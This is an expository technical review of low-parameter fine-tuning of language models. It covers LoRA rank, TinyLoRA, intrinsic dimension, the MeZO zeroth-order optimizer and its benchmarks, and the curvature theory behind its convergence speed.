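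High-rank LoRA reduced the loss at the same pace as full fine-tuning. Lower ranks kept up at first and then fell behind, and the lower the rank, the sooner this happened. Their loss kept falling, but more slowly, which Thinking Machines attributes to the update running out of capacity. With large batches, LoRA did worse than full fine-tuning at every rank, probably because a product of two matrices is harder to optimize than a single matrix.

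In reinforcement learning, where the model tries to solve problems and learns from whether its answers are right, even rank 1 matched full fine-tuning. Rank-1 LoRA trains about 3 million parameters in the 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Schulman and colleagues attribute the difference from supervised training to the amount of information in the training data. Supervised training teaches the model to predict given text, which contains about one bit of information per token. In this kind of reinforcement learning, an attempt thousands of tokens long provides only about one bit, which is whether the answer was right. A run with 10,000 problems and 32 attempts at each provides at most 320,000 bits, so 3 million parameters are more than enough.

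The same estimate gives a rough limit on how much supervised data a rank-1 update can store. Earlier work on synthetic data found that networks can store about 2 bits per parameter. At that rate, a rank-1 update could hold around 6 million tokens of text, and many supervised datasets are larger. Dataset size overstates the capacity needed, because a model can learn useful patterns from a text without memorizing it. Nobody has a good way to measure how much capacity that learning takes.

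### Mathematical reasoning with 13 trained parameters

If reinforcement learning supplies so little information, even rank 1 may be far more than it needs. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, went down to a single trained number. Their method, TinyLoRA, first uses a singular value decomposition, which writes a weight matrix W as UΣVᵀ, a ranked list of input and output directions with a strength for each pair. It keeps only the two strongest pairs and changes the matrix to

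W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + v_uP_u)Vᵀ

Each Pᵢ is a fixed random 2 × 2 matrix, and training adjusts only the numbers v₁ to v_u. Layers can share these numbers, so the total can be smaller than the number of layers. The random matrices only affect how the strongest existing directions are mixed, so this is quite different from training in a random subspace of all the parameters.

Morris and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with 7.6 billion parameters, on maths problems. For each update size, the table shows the model's average score on six maths benchmarks and its improvement as a share of the improvement from full fine-tuning.

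| Trained parameters | Average score | Share of the full improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.3 | 0% |
| 13 | 50.1 | 66% |
| 196 | 53.2 | 87% |
| 392 | 54.4 | 95% |
| 100,352 | 54.6 | 96% |
| 7.6 billion | 55.2 | 100% |

The figures for zero and 7.6 billion parameters come from another team's runs, so small differences between the rows mean little. The smaller 3-billion-parameter version got only 29% of its full improvement from 16 trained parameters, which fits the trend that larger models need fewer trained parameters.

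Supervised training did much worse than reinforcement learning at this size. On GSM8K, reinforcement learning reached 91% with 13 trained parameters and 95% with 120, while supervised training reached 83% and 84%. Morris and colleagues give two figures for the starting score, 76% in their main discussion of GSM8K and 88.2% in the benchmark table, so the gain from training 13 parameters with reinforcement learning could be about 15 points or about 3.

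Thirteen 16-bit numbers hold 208 bits, far too little to teach a model arithmetic or algebra. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already has the knowledge and that training changes its style, for example by making it write longer solutions, which is known to help on such tasks. Llama models needed about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models, possibly because Qwen's pretraining data included similar problems. All the tasks were mathematical, so it's unclear whether tiny updates would work as well on other kinds of tasks.

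### What the 90% threshold measures

Intrinsic dimension is defined relative to a final score, which can make a task look easier than it is. On MRPC, a model that always answers that the two sentences match gets about 68% right. Hu and colleagues report 90.9% for RoBERTa-Large after full fine-tuning, so the 90% threshold is 81.8%, and reaching it takes only about 60% of the improvement over always giving the same answer. In the benchmark table of Morris and colleagues, the 7-billion-parameter model starts at 96% of its fully trained GSM8K score, so its intrinsic dimension would be zero by the 90% rule. The dimension for the last few percent may be much higher, as Li and colleagues found when they tried a threshold of 100%.

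The result also depends on the task, the model and the way the experimenter draws the subspace. *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) cautions that the result may reflect artifacts of particular model families or datasets. Each measurement is an upper estimate, because a different projection or a better-tuned run might succeed with a smaller k. Aghajanyan and colleagues thought the true values for their tasks were probably much lower than their measurements.

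Nearly all of these experiments used backpropagation, which gave the optimizer the exact slopes of the batch loss in all k directions at every step. This is their most important limitation as evidence about random-direction training. Reinforcement learning adds noise because the model's attempts vary, but Morris and colleagues and Thinking Machines still computed the slopes by backpropagation. The exceptions are the pendulum, humanoid and Pong tasks, which Li and colleagues trained by evolution strategies inside the subspace. In the other experiments, a low intrinsic dimension shows that gradient descent can find a good solution in a small subspace of the parameters, but not how many forward passes a method without gradients would need to find one.

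## MeZO in 2023: fine-tuning with two forward passes per step

The intrinsic-dimension experiments on language models computed gradients with backpropagation. Malladi and colleagues instead developed MeZO (memory-efficient zeroth-order optimizer), which fine-tunes a language model using the two-point estimate, normally with one random direction per step. The estimate was already three decades old. They contributed an implementation that needs almost no more memory than running the model, and experiments on models with up to 66 billion parameters.

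### Regenerating the random direction

A simple implementation doubles the memory, because the direction z has as many components as the model has parameters. MeZO never stores z. A computer's random number generator produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same number, called the seed, so a program can throw z away and generate it again. One training step goes like this:

1. Draw a batch of examples and a seed.
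2. Generate z from the seed, add εz to the parameters in place, and run the batch through the model to get the loss L₊.
3. Reset the generator to the seed, generate z again, subtract 2εz, and run the same batch to get L₋.
4. Reset the generator and add εz, which restores the original parameters.
5. Compute the slope (L₊ − L₋)/2ε, a single number.
6. Reset the generator once more and subtract η × slope × z from the parameters.

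Generating z one component at a time would be slow, so in practice the program generates the components for a whole weight matrix at once. The extra memory is then the size of the largest matrix, which is 0.86 GB for OPT-66B, the largest model in the experiments.

The same trick also shrinks the storage needed for a fine-tuned model. Each update is a known random vector times one measured slope, so the whole change to OPT-66B's 66 billion parameters is a weighted sum of 20,000 random directions. A seed and the 20,000 slopes are enough to rebuild the trained model from the original, without the training data or any forward passes. They take up less than 0.1 MB, compared with 38 MB for a LoRA update.

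### Results on RoBERTa and OPT

Malladi and colleagues first trained RoBERTa-large, which has 350 million parameters, for 100,000 MeZO steps and compared the result with 1,000 Adam steps using backpropagation. In the six tasks, the model identifies the sentiment or topic of a sentence, or decides whether one sentence follows from another. The table shows accuracy after training on 512 examples per class.

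| Task | Before training | MeZO, all parameters | Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment, 2 classes) | 79.0 | 93.3 | 93.9 |
| SST-5 (sentiment, 5 classes) | 35.5 | 53.2 | 55.9 |
| TREC (topic of a question) | 32.0 | 94.3 | 97.3 |
| RTE (inference) | 51.4 | 78.6 | 82.7 |
| SNLI (inference) | 50.2 | 83.0 | 88.7 |
| MNLI (inference) | 48.8 | 78.3 | 84.4 |

"Fine-Tuning Language Models with Just Forward Passes" describes MeZO as within 5 points of backpropagation on every task. This holds for the best of three versions, which train all parameters, a LoRA update, or a prefix (a few trainable vectors that the model treats as extra context in each layer). When all parameters are trained, the gap on MNLI is 6.1 points, or 11.3 with only 16 examples per class.

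The larger models came from the OPT family. On these models, MeZO ran for 20,000 steps and backpropagation for 625, with 1,000 training examples per task. The table gives the scores for OPT-13B on all eleven tasks.

| Task | Before training | MeZO, all parameters | MeZO, best version | Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 58.8 | 91.4 | 91.4 | 92.0 |
| RTE (inference) | 59.6 | 66.1 | 70.8 | 70.8 |
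| CB (inference) | 46.4 | 67.9 | 69.6 | 83.9 |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | 59.0 | 67.6 | 73.8 | 77.1 |
| WSC (what a pronoun refers to) | 38.5 | 63.5 | 64.4 | 63.5 |
| WIC (word meaning in two sentences) | 55.0 | 61.1 | 61.1 | 70.1 |
| MultiRC (checking answers about a text) | 46.9 | 60.1 | 63.7 | 71.1 |
| COPA (cause and effect) | 80.0 | 88.0 | 88.0 | 79.0 |
| ReCoRD (filling a gap in a summary) | 81.2 | 81.7 | 81.7 | 74.1 |
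| SQuAD (questions about a text) | 46.2 | 84.7 | 84.7 | 84.9 |
| DROP (questions about a text) | 14.6 | 30.9 | 31.4 | 31.3 |

MeZO came within one point of backpropagation, or beat it, on seven of the eleven tasks. The count is six if we include only the version that tunes all parameters, instead of the best version for each task. Some of these successes are weaker than they look. On COPA and ReCoRD, backpropagation left the model worse than it was before training, and MeZO improved ReCoRD by only half a point. On WSC, MeZO, backpropagation and a simple classifier on top of the frozen model all scored 63.5, as did MeZO on the 30- and 66-billion-parameter models, so they probably all learned to give the more common answer. The clearest successes are SST-2, SQuAD and DROP, where MeZO improved the model a great deal and about matched backpropagation. On CB, WIC and MultiRC, MeZO was 7 to 14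 points behind.

The models with 30 and 66 billion parameters have no backpropagation baseline, which would have required enormous computing resources. MeZO raised OPT-66B from 57.5 to 93.6 on SST-2 and from 48.1 to 85.0 on SQuAD, but both runs trained only a prefix. When it trained all 66 billion parameters, MeZO reached 91.2 on SST-2 but failed to train on SQuAD without further tuning. Neither version beat the model without fine-tuning on RTE.

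MeZO can also train directly on accuracy, which has no useful derivative. On SNLI this worked almost as well as training on the usual loss (82.7 against 83.0), but on TREC it was much worse (68.6 against 94.3).

### Step counts against the worst case

MeZO took 100 times as many steps as backpropagation on RoBERTa-large and 32 times as many on OPT-13B (20,000 instead of 625). At 2.7 seconds per step, the OPT-13B run lasted 15 hours. If the slowdown had been proportional to the number of parameters, the factors would have been 350 million and 13 billion, and the OPT-13B run would have needed 8 trillion steps, or about 700,000 years.

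The ratios 100 and 32 are not strictly slowdown factors, because Malladi and colleagues chose both step counts in advance and did not measure how long each method took to reach the same loss. Backpropagation had mostly converged after its 625 steps, while MeZO was still improving at the end of its run, so the true factor must be higher than 32 on the tasks where MeZO finished behind. The batches also differed, with 16 examples for MeZO and 8 for backpropagation, and backpropagation used Adam, whereas the theorems assume plain gradient descent. But even if the true factor for OPT-13B were a thousand times larger than 32, it would still be about 400,000 times smaller than the number of parameters, which sets the worst-case slowdown.

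### Memory and time

On MultiRC, with texts of about 400 tokens, fine-tuning OPT-13B took 26 GB of GPU memory with MeZO and 316 GB with Adam and backpropagation. The claim of a twelvefold saving comes from this comparison. Training only a prefix by backpropagation still took 158 GB. One 80 GB GPU could train a 30-billion-parameter model with MeZO but only a 2.7-billion-parameter model with backpropagation.

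Malladi and colleagues did not use standard memory-saving methods for backpropagation, such as gradient checkpointing, which stores only some of the intermediate results and recomputes the rest. In *Revisiting Zeroth-Order Optimization for Memory-Efficient LLM Fine-Tuning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) found a smaller saving for the same model and dataset with batches of four. MeZO needed 64 GB, plain gradient descent 148 GB and Adam 245 GB. Part of this saving came from loading the weights in 16-bit precision for MeZO but in full precision for backpropagation.

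The time saved depends on the size of the model. Combining the measured times per step with the step counts of the experiments gives these totals:

| Model | MeZO, GPU-hours | Backpropagation, GPU-hours | Backpropagation, elapsed hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 4.5 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| OPT-13B | 15 | 9.5 | 2.4 |
| OPT-30B | 33 | 63 | 7.9 |

MeZO ran on one GPU, so its elapsed time equals its GPU-hours. The paper claims that MeZO halves the GPU-hours only for the 30-billion-parameter model, where backpropagation needed eight GPUs and spent much of its time passing data between them. Malladi and colleagues say this advantage depends heavily on the implementation. At the speeds Zhang and colleagues measured for OPT-13B, 20,000 steps of MeZO would take about 62 GPU-hours, compared with about 7 for 625 steps of gradient descent.

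### MeZO needs a prompt

MeZO worked only when a prompt turned the task into one the model already knew from pretraining. For sentiment, the prompt adds "It was" and a blank after the sentence, and the model chooses between "great" and "terrible" to fill it. Predicting a missing word is exactly what RoBERTa did in pretraining. In a small test with 16 examples per class, accuracy with and without the prompt was:

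| | SST-2 | SNLI | TREC |
|---|---|---|---|
| With prompt | 89.6 | 65.1 | 66.7 |
| Without prompt | 51.9 | 34.8 | 19.5 |

SST-2 has two classes, SNLI three and TREC six, so the scores without a prompt are about what guessing would give.

Zhang and colleagues repeated the test on RoBERTa-large, with gradient descent for comparison. Removing the prompt lowered accuracy on SST-2 by 10.2 points for MeZO and 0.1 for gradient descent. On RTE, accuracy fell by 8.3 and 9.5 points. MeZO therefore relied on the prompt more than gradient descent did only on SST-2, and even there it reached 79.2% without one, well above chance. The prompt probably makes MeZO much faster, but it doesn't seem to be strictly necessary.

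### Tuning fewer parameters does not speed it up

The three versions of MeZO directly test the worst-case theory. In RoBERTa-large, a rank-8 LoRA update has about 0.8 million parameters, over 400 times fewer than the full model. If the number of steps were proportional to d, the LoRA version should have needed hundreds of times fewer steps. Malladi and colleagues plotted the loss on SST-2 and SNLI and found that it fell at about the same rate for the full, LoRA and prefix versions.

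This is good evidence against a slowdown proportional to d, but limited evidence for any particular alternative. The plots cover two tasks and the first 5,000 of 100,000 steps. LoRA changes the shape of the loss as well as the number of parameters, and the best learning rates were different. By the trace formula, similar speeds mean that the ratio of total curvature to curvature along the gradient was about the same in all three cases, but it could be small for different reasons.

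Malladi and colleagues also tried several ways of improving the estimate, and most made little difference. With the total number of forward passes fixed at 10,000, averaging 4 or 16 directions per step gave about the same accuracy as using one. On SST-2, accuracy was 89.6% with one direction, 89.5% with four and 90.4% with sixteen. The theory predicts this as long as the number of directions is well below the slowdown factor.

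Replacing the two-point estimate with one that uses a single forward pass per step, and compares its loss with the loss from the previous step, did reduce accuracy. For the same number of forward passes, accuracy fell from 92.7 to 73.0 on TREC and from 74.4 to 61.0 on MNLI. The two losses in the single-pass estimate come from different batches, so the differences between the batches do not cancel. The lower bounds for one and two evaluations differ for the same reason.

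### The theory

To explain the speed, Malladi and colleagues replaced the usual smoothness assumption with one about total curvature. Take the current parameters θ and a learning rate η, and let G be the length of the longest gradient that any single training example produces at θ. The loss has local effective rank r if some matrix M meets two conditions:

- At every point within a distance ηdG of θ, the curvature of the loss in each direction is at most the curvature of M in that direction, and M's largest eigenvalue is at most ℓ.
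- The effective rank of M, which is its trace divided by its largest eigenvalue, is at most r.

Under this assumption, one step of MeZO satisfies

E L(θ − ηĝ) ≤ L(θ) − η|g|² + ½η²ℓγ E|g_B|²

where g_B is the gradient on a random batch and γ is of order r/n. Ordinary stochastic gradient descent obeys the same inequality with γ = 1. If MeZO's learning rate is γ times smaller, its guaranteed drop in loss per step is also γ times smaller, so the method is slower by a factor of γ.

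The proof adapts the trace formula to batch gradients and n directions. The trace of M is at most rℓ and the curvature along the gradient is at most ℓ, which gives γ ≈ (r + 1)/n + 1. With one direction per step, the slowdown is about r + 2. Without the assumption, r can be as large as d, which gives the classical result. If the factor of 32 for OPT-13B were a true slowdown and the bound were tight, r would be about 30.

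The theorem covers one step. For a whole run, Malladi and colleagues add two conditions. The first is the Polyak-Łojasiewicz inequality,

½|g|² ≥ μ(L(θ) − L*)

where L* is the lowest possible loss and μ is a positive constant. It requires the gradient to be large wherever the loss is far from its minimum, which rules out plateaus and poor local minima. Strongly convex losses satisfy it, and so do some non-convex ones. The other condition is that the noise in the batch gradients shrinks as the loss approaches L*. For some constant α, the total variance of the gradient on a single example must be at most α(L(θ) − L*). MeZO with batches of B examples then gets within δ of the minimum in a number of steps of order

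(r/n + 1) · (ℓ/μ + ℓα/(μ²B)) · log((L(θ₀) − L*)/δ)

The product of the last two factors is the step count for ordinary stochastic gradient descent, so the slowdown for the whole run is again of order r/n + 1. Malladi and colleagues showed that the noise condition holds for squared loss if the model can fit the training data exactly and its outputs do not change too fast with the parameters. In that case α grows in proportion to the number of training examples. They did not show that the Polyak-Łojasiewicz inequality holds for language models.

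### Is the assumption true of language models?

Malladi and colleagues did not measure r for any of their models. They wrote that measuring the effective rank of a large language model's Hessian on a reasonably sized dataset would take too much computation, and relied instead on three indirect arguments.

One possible reason prompts help is that they make the fine-tuning objective similar to the pretraining objective, so the model starts as if it had already trained on the task for a long time. The loss should then be well behaved near the starting point. This explanation fits the experiments with and without prompts, but those experiments measured accuracy, not curvature.

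Earlier studies also found that the Hessians of trained networks had a few large eigenvalues and many close to zero. Malladi and colleagues say that the number of large eigenvalues is an upper bound on the effective rank. This bound is safe only if the small eigenvalues have a small sum. In a model with 13 billion parameters, eigenvalues that average a hundred-millionth of the largest would add 130 to the effective rank.

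The MeZO paper's last argument for the assumption is that fine-tuning has a low intrinsic dimension. It cites Li and colleagues (2018) and Aghajanyan and colleagues as showing that fine-tuning can take place in a subspace of fewer than 200 dimensions. That figure is close to the 207 that Aghajanyan and colleagues found for RoBERTa-Large on MRPC, the lowest in their comparison. But a good solution in a small subspace does not imply that the Hessian has a small trace.

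The size of the neighbourhood is also a problem. For OPT-13B and a learning rate of 10⁻⁷, ηd is 1,300, so a single matrix has to bound the curvature at every point within a distance of 1,300 times the length of the longest gradient. A typical step is about η√d, or 0.011, times the length of the batch gradient. The radius is so large because the proof covers the worst possible draw, in which z points exactly along the gradient. Such draws practically never happen, so a proof that excluded them could probably use a much smaller neighbourhood. With the current radius, the r in the theorem may be far larger than the effective rank at θ.

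Park, Yun and colleagues (2025), in *Elucidating Subspace Perturbation in Zeroth-Order Optimization*, criticise the size of this neighbourhood and the theorem's reliance on the limit of an infinitely small probe. Their own version allows a probe of finite width, and the radius of its neighbourhood grows with s, the number of dimensions perturbed, instead of d. This is an improvement for methods that perturb only some of the parameters at each step, but for MeZO s equals d, so the neighbourhood is as large as before.

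### The 2024 benchmark

Zhang and colleagues, one of whom had also worked on MeZO, tested it and other methods that avoid backpropagation on five families of models, including LLaMA2 and Mistral. They kept the budgets of 20,000 steps for MeZO and 625 for training with backpropagation. The table compares MeZO with the better of gradient descent and Adam on two tasks, each with two possible answers. All three methods train LoRA updates. COPA asks for the likelier cause or effect of an event, and WinoGrande tests commonsense reasoning with ambiguous sentences.

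| Model | COPA, MeZO | COPA, backpropagation | WinoGrande, MeZO | WinoGrande, backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-13B | 87 | 88 | 62.6 | 68.9 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 86 | 85 | 64.3 | 69.5 |
| Vicuna-7B | 83 | 84 | 65.6 | 70.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 90 | 90 | 68.7 | 76.9 |

MeZO matched backpropagation on COPA and was 4 to 8 points behind on WinoGrande. COPA left the model little to learn, since in the experiments of Malladi and colleagues, OPT-13B got 80% right before any training and 87% with 32 solved examples in its prompt. WinoGrande is harder and so the better test, and there the same number of steps wasn't enough for MeZO to match backpropagation.

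The benchmark also included forward-mode differentiation, which computes the exact slope along z in a single pass but uses more memory. With one direction per step, it did hardly better than MeZO on WinoGrande (62.9 against 62.6 for OPT-13B). As in Nesterov's tests, the loss of accuracy therefore comes from the random choice of direction rather than from finite differences. Exact slopes gave an advantage of 1 to 2 points only with more than 500 directions per step, on a smaller model.

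Of the variants, a version of Adam that uses random-direction estimates was the most accurate in four of eight settings on SST-2, but it needed 158 GB of memory for OPT-13B, more than gradient descent with backpropagation. Dividing the model into 26 blocks and perturbing each separately also helped, and many later methods developed this idea.

### What followed in 2025 and 2026

Much of the later work tries to reduce the number of steps while keeping the memory saving. *FZOO* uses batches of one-sided estimates and converges in far fewer steps than MeZO. *AdaMeZO* (2026), a version of Adam that doesn't store the running averages, reaches MeZO's stopping point on MeZO's set of tasks with up to 70% fewer forward passes. *GRZO* (2026) uses the examples in one batch to get several nearly independent directions, still with two forward passes, and outperforms MeZO across models and tasks.

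Other researchers question how much of this progress is due to better methods. *On Adaptivity in Zeroth-Order Optimization* (Dbouk, Gazagnadou and colleagues, 2026) compares MeZO with random-direction versions of Adam on Llama-3.2 and Qwen-3 models with up to 8 billion parameters. With each method's learning rate carefully tuned, MeZO did about as well as the others with LoRA. On SQuAD, for example, Qwen-3 8B's score rose from 31.5 to 82.7 with MeZO and to 83.2 with the Adam version.

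They also explain why. Adam gives each parameter its own step size, based on the typical size of that parameter's gradient. With n random directions, the average square of the i-th component of the estimate is

(|g|² + gᵢ²)/n + gᵢ²

In a large model, gᵢ² is tiny compared with |g|², so this is almost the same for every parameter and Adam has nothing to adapt to. The Adam versions do tolerate a badly chosen learning rate better than MeZO does. Claims of a large speed-up over MeZO therefore depend on how well MeZO's learning rate was tuned. Malladi and colleagues tried only two or three values on OPT.

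The SST-2 results also show that the original tasks have quickly lost their value as tests. Qwen-3 8B scored 93.0% before fine-tuning and 93.7% after it, while OPT-13B had started at 58.8%.

Researchers have moved most of the weights out of GPU memory, which is easier without a backward pass. According to *DistZO2* (2025), such systems can fine-tune models with up to 175 billion parameters using 18 GB of GPU memory.

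It is much less clear how well MeZO works beyond short tasks with fixed answers. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that much of the research on such methods uses fixed objectives of this kind. In training for reasoning, the model instead writes out whole solutions, which vary between attempts, and a program scores the final answers. *Trust the Direction, Search the Step* (2026) adapted MeZO to this kind of training and found that MeZO's average performance was low. In two settings, all three runs produced some correct answers after the first pass through the data and none at the end. Possible causes are the random updates, weak reward signals and sensitivity to the learning rate, but the experiments do not separate them.

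The theory has changed less than the methods. *Learning a Zeroth-Order Optimizer for Fine-Tuning LLMs* (2025) takes the assumption of a low effective rank and the one-step theorem directly from Malladi and colleagues. Others still regard the speed as a paradox. In *Learning Dynamics of Zeroth-Order Optimization*, for example, Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) look for the explanation in the model's predictions instead of the curvature of its loss.

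## Whether low intrinsic dimension implies fast convergence

Malladi and colleagues cited low intrinsic dimension as evidence for low effective rank. The two are easy to confuse, partly because Park and colleagues use "intrinsic dimension" to mean the trace divided by the largest eigenvalue, which is the effective rank.

A low intrinsic dimension means that a small random subspace contains a good solution, but it doesn't determine how many steps training takes to find one. To converge quickly, random-direction training needs a low effective rank, because each step is mostly random movement, and that movement must not raise the loss much.

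Convergence can be slow even when intrinsic dimension is low. Suppose a quadratic loss has a billion parameters, with curvature 1,000 in ten directions, curvature 1 in another, and no curvature in the rest. The run starts with the steep directions at their minimum, so all of the loss lies in the gentle one. Only eleven curvatures are nonzero, so a random 11-dimensional subspace almost always contains a perfect solution. A method that tries one random direction per step still needs about 14,000 steps to bring the average loss down to 1% of its starting value, even at its best constant learning rate, because every step moves the parameters along the steep directions. Those directions also limit the learning rate of gradient descent, which needs about 1,150 steps at a rate just below 2/1,000. The random-direction method is slower by a factor of about 12, which is 2 plus the effective rank of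 10.

### One formula for both methods

Draw k random directions z₁, …, z_k with normally distributed components, and let training change only the k coordinates along them. The slope along the i-th coordinate is zᵢ·g. A gradient step in these coordinates with learning rate s/k moves the parameters by

−(s/k) Σᵢ (zᵢ·g) zᵢ

Averaging k random-direction estimates gives the same step. The only difference is that it gets the slopes from 2k forward passes instead of backpropagation.

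To find the average effect on a quadratic loss, expand the curvature term into k² products of pairs of estimates. In k of them, an estimate meets itself, and the trace formula gives |g|²(tr H + 2h), where h is the curvature along the gradient. In the other k(k − 1), two independent estimates meet. Each averages to g, so the product averages |g|²h. The expected change in the loss is therefore

−s|g|² + ½s²|g|² [h + (tr H + h)/k]

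which is close to −s|g|² + ½s²|g|²(h + tr H/k) unless k is very small. With the best learning rate, this gives the earlier one-step slowdown for k directions, 1 + (tr H/h + 1)/k:

| tr H/h | k = 1 | k = 100 | k = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 32 | 1.3 | 1.03 |
| 1,000 | 1,002 | 11 | 2 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,002 | 10,001 | 1,001 |

When the total curvature is small, a step in a small random subspace does nearly as well as a full gradient step, and a step along a single random direction is not much worse. For a given total curvature, these comparisons do not depend on the number of parameters.

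On a quadratic loss, part of the converse also holds. Suppose the starting point differs from the minimum only along one direction, by a distance R, and the curvature in that direction is h. A random subspace is almost perpendicular to that direction, so a point in the subspace must travel about R√(d/k) to move R along the direction. The movement in other directions adds about R² tr H/(2k) to the loss, where the trace excludes the one direction. The ratio of this added loss to the starting loss, ½hR², is c = tr H/(hk), and the best point in the subspace leaves a fraction c/(1 + c) of the starting loss. Removing 90% of the starting loss therefore takes about 9 tr H/h dimensions.

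A low intrinsic dimension limits the sum of many small curvatures but not the size of a few large ones, because the subspace can use one dimension to cancel each steep direction. If the 322 dimensions that RoBERTa-Large needed for MRPC had removed 90% of a quadratic loss, the curvatures of the flat directions could have summed to at most about 36 times the curvature along the gradient. That would be low enough for fast random-direction training, but the experiment differed from this calculation in several ways.

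### Where the link breaks

The threshold for intrinsic dimension was a share of the final accuracy. Accuracy improves when the right answer becomes more probable than the wrong one, which can happen after a small shift in probabilities that leaves most of the loss. The dimension needed to remove 90% of the loss may therefore be much larger than 322.

The formula also assumes new directions at every step, while the intrinsic-dimension experiments drew one subspace and kept it. After the first step, the position depends on the subspace, so the formula's averages no longer apply. Training in a fixed subspace cannot get below the lowest loss inside it, but the k exact slopes also reflect the damage from sideways movement, so the optimizer can undo it. Drawing new directions at every step removes that limit, but the noise left in flat directions builds up, as in the earlier example with a billion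 tiny eigenvalues.

Another problem is that the curvature at the starting point predicts the result only if it stays about the same over the distances the parameters move, which are large. By the calculation above, the distance from the start to a solution in RoBERTa-Large's 322-dimensional subspace is about 1,000 times the length of the useful movement along the gradient. In random-direction training, if the gradient stays roughly constant for T steps, the sideways displacement is √(d/T) times as long as the movement along the gradient, or about 800 times as long for OPT-13B after 20,000 steps.

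*A Defense of the Quadratic Model* (Meterez, Nair and colleagues, 2026) tested how long a quadratic approximation of the loss stays accurate during pretraining. The researchers trained a language model with 150 million parameters on 3 billion tokens and saved a copy after every tenth of the run. From each copy, they trained for another tenth on a quadratic approximation of the loss around that copy, then compared the true loss of the result with that of the original run. With batches of 64 sequences, the decreases in loss from the two methods agreed to within 10% for at most 0.3% of the run when they started in the first 60%, and for 8.4% when they started at 90%. This is mildly encouraging for fine-tuning, which starts from a finished model. But the updates came from Adam with exact batch gradients, and the data stayed the same, so the test did not involve long random detours or a new task.

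### Curvature in small networks

The argument for low effective rank started with image classifiers. In 2016 and 2017, Levent Sagun and colleagues found that the Hessian's eigenvalues separate during training into many near zero and a few much larger positive ones. Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer (2018), in *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace*, report that the number of large eigenvalues equals the number of classes, so a network that recognises ten digits has about ten. Behrooz Ghorbani and Vardan Papyan then found the same pattern in larger image networks.

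They used the Lanczos method, which repeatedly multiplies a random vector by the Hessian without ever writing the Hessian out. Each product takes a few backward passes. After m products, the method returns m representative eigenvalues, each weighted by how many true eigenvalues it represents. The results show clearly that a few directions are much steeper than the rest. They are weaker evidence about the trace, because the eigenvalues near zero may contribute the most to it.

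Estimating the trace is much easier, because a random-direction run needs only one extra forward pass per step to measure the curvature zᵀHz, which averages to the trace. The typical relative error of one measurement is √(2/p), or 10% for p = 200, where p is the participation ratio, the squared trace divided by the trace of H². Numerical precision is the difficulty, because with a probe width of 0.001 and a trace of 1,000, curvature changes the sum of the two probe losses by only 0.001.

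### Curvature in language models

Meterez and colleagues made the most detailed measurement of a language model's spectrum, using 1,200 Lanczos steps. For models trained with batches of 1 and 64, the eigenvalues split into a head and a long tail. The head had about as many eigenvalues as the vocabulary has tokens, 8,192. This extends the pattern from image classifiers, where the head has about one eigenvalue per class, since predicting the next token is classification with one class per token. In the tail, the i-th eigenvalue fell roughly as 1/i^0.96 for the Gauss-Newton matrix and as 1/i^0.65 for the Hessian. The Gauss-Newton matrix is the part of the Hessian that remains if the network's outputs are treated as linear in its parameters, and it has no negative eigenvalues.

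By the power-law result of Yue and colleagues, the trace grows with the number of parameters at both exponents, but at very different rates. If each power law held from the largest eigenvalue to the smallest, the effective rank would be:

| Parameters | Exponent 0.96 | Exponent 0.65 |
|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 29 | 2,100 |
| 70 billion | 43 | 18,000 |

These are extrapolations. The real spectra have a separate head, Meterez and colleagues rescaled each layer by its learning-rate multiplier, and the Hessian's negative eigenvalues lower its trace. Still, random-direction training would be practical at any size under the first column's values, but very slow for large models under the second's.

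Even 1,200 Lanczos steps leave part of the trace uncertain. Meterez and colleagues estimate that m steps resolve eigenvalues down to about 1/m² of the largest, which here is about 1/1,500,000. Their model has 168 million parameters, including the layers that convert between tokens and vectors. If all its eigenvalues were at this limit, they would add about 110 to the effective rank.

For the largest models, density plots of the spectrum are so coarse that they are compatible with almost any slowdown. *HessFormer* (2025) estimated the spectrum of a DeepSeek model with 70 billion parameters, but rounding errors limited the method to about ten steps. Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, also used ten steps for OpenAI's open-weight model with 120 billion parameters. They found very large negative eigenvalues, which mean that the loss curves downward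 in some directions. By the 1/m² rule, ten steps cannot resolve eigenvalues below about 1% of the largest. If all 120 billion eigenvalues were just below that limit, the effective rank would be over a billion.

Granziol and Juarev also tested whether each layer's curvature can be studied separately. They multiplied a random vector by the full Hessian of a 1.3-billion-parameter coding model on a fine-tuning task, and then by a version without the terms that link different layers. The two results were nearly orthogonal, with an average cosine of 0.004. The largest eigenvalue, and with it the effective rank, therefore has to be computed from the whole Hessian, although the trace is still the sum of the layers' traces.

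Apart from that test, the evidence comes from general text, whereas MeZO's assumption concerns the loss on a prompted task. In a task such as sentiment classification, the model chooses between two words, so there may be far fewer steep directions. *Does SGD Really Happen in Tiny Subspaces?* (Song, Ahn and Yun, 2024) reports that in a transformer trained on the sentiment task SST-2, two eigenvalues were much larger than the next two.

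### Does gradient descent use only a few directions?

In classifiers with k classes, Gur-Ari and colleagues also measured the share of the gradient's squared length that lies in the space of the k steepest directions. This share rose close to 1 early in training in a fully connected network on MNIST and in two convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. The steep space changed little over hundreds of steps, whereas the space of the next ten directions kept shifting. They reasoned that a small step along the part of the gradient in the steep space would lower the loss almost as much as a step along the full gradient, and concluded that learning may happen in a tiny, slowly changing subspace.

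If that were right, training would need only about ten directions, and the curvature along the gradient would be high compared with the trace. Both would favour random-direction methods. Song and colleagues directly tested whether training needs only those few directions. They trained networks normally until about 95% of the gradient's length lay in the steep space, then continued with two runs, one that kept only the part of each update in the steep space and one that removed it. They recomputed the steep space at each step.

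The run that kept only the steep part of each update stopped improving. The run that removed the steep part lowered the loss as well as ordinary training did, although it discarded most of each update. This happened in a fully connected network, a convolutional network and a transformer, and with several optimizers. The transformer's accuracy was only about 69% at the switch, so the effect was not limited to the last stage of training.

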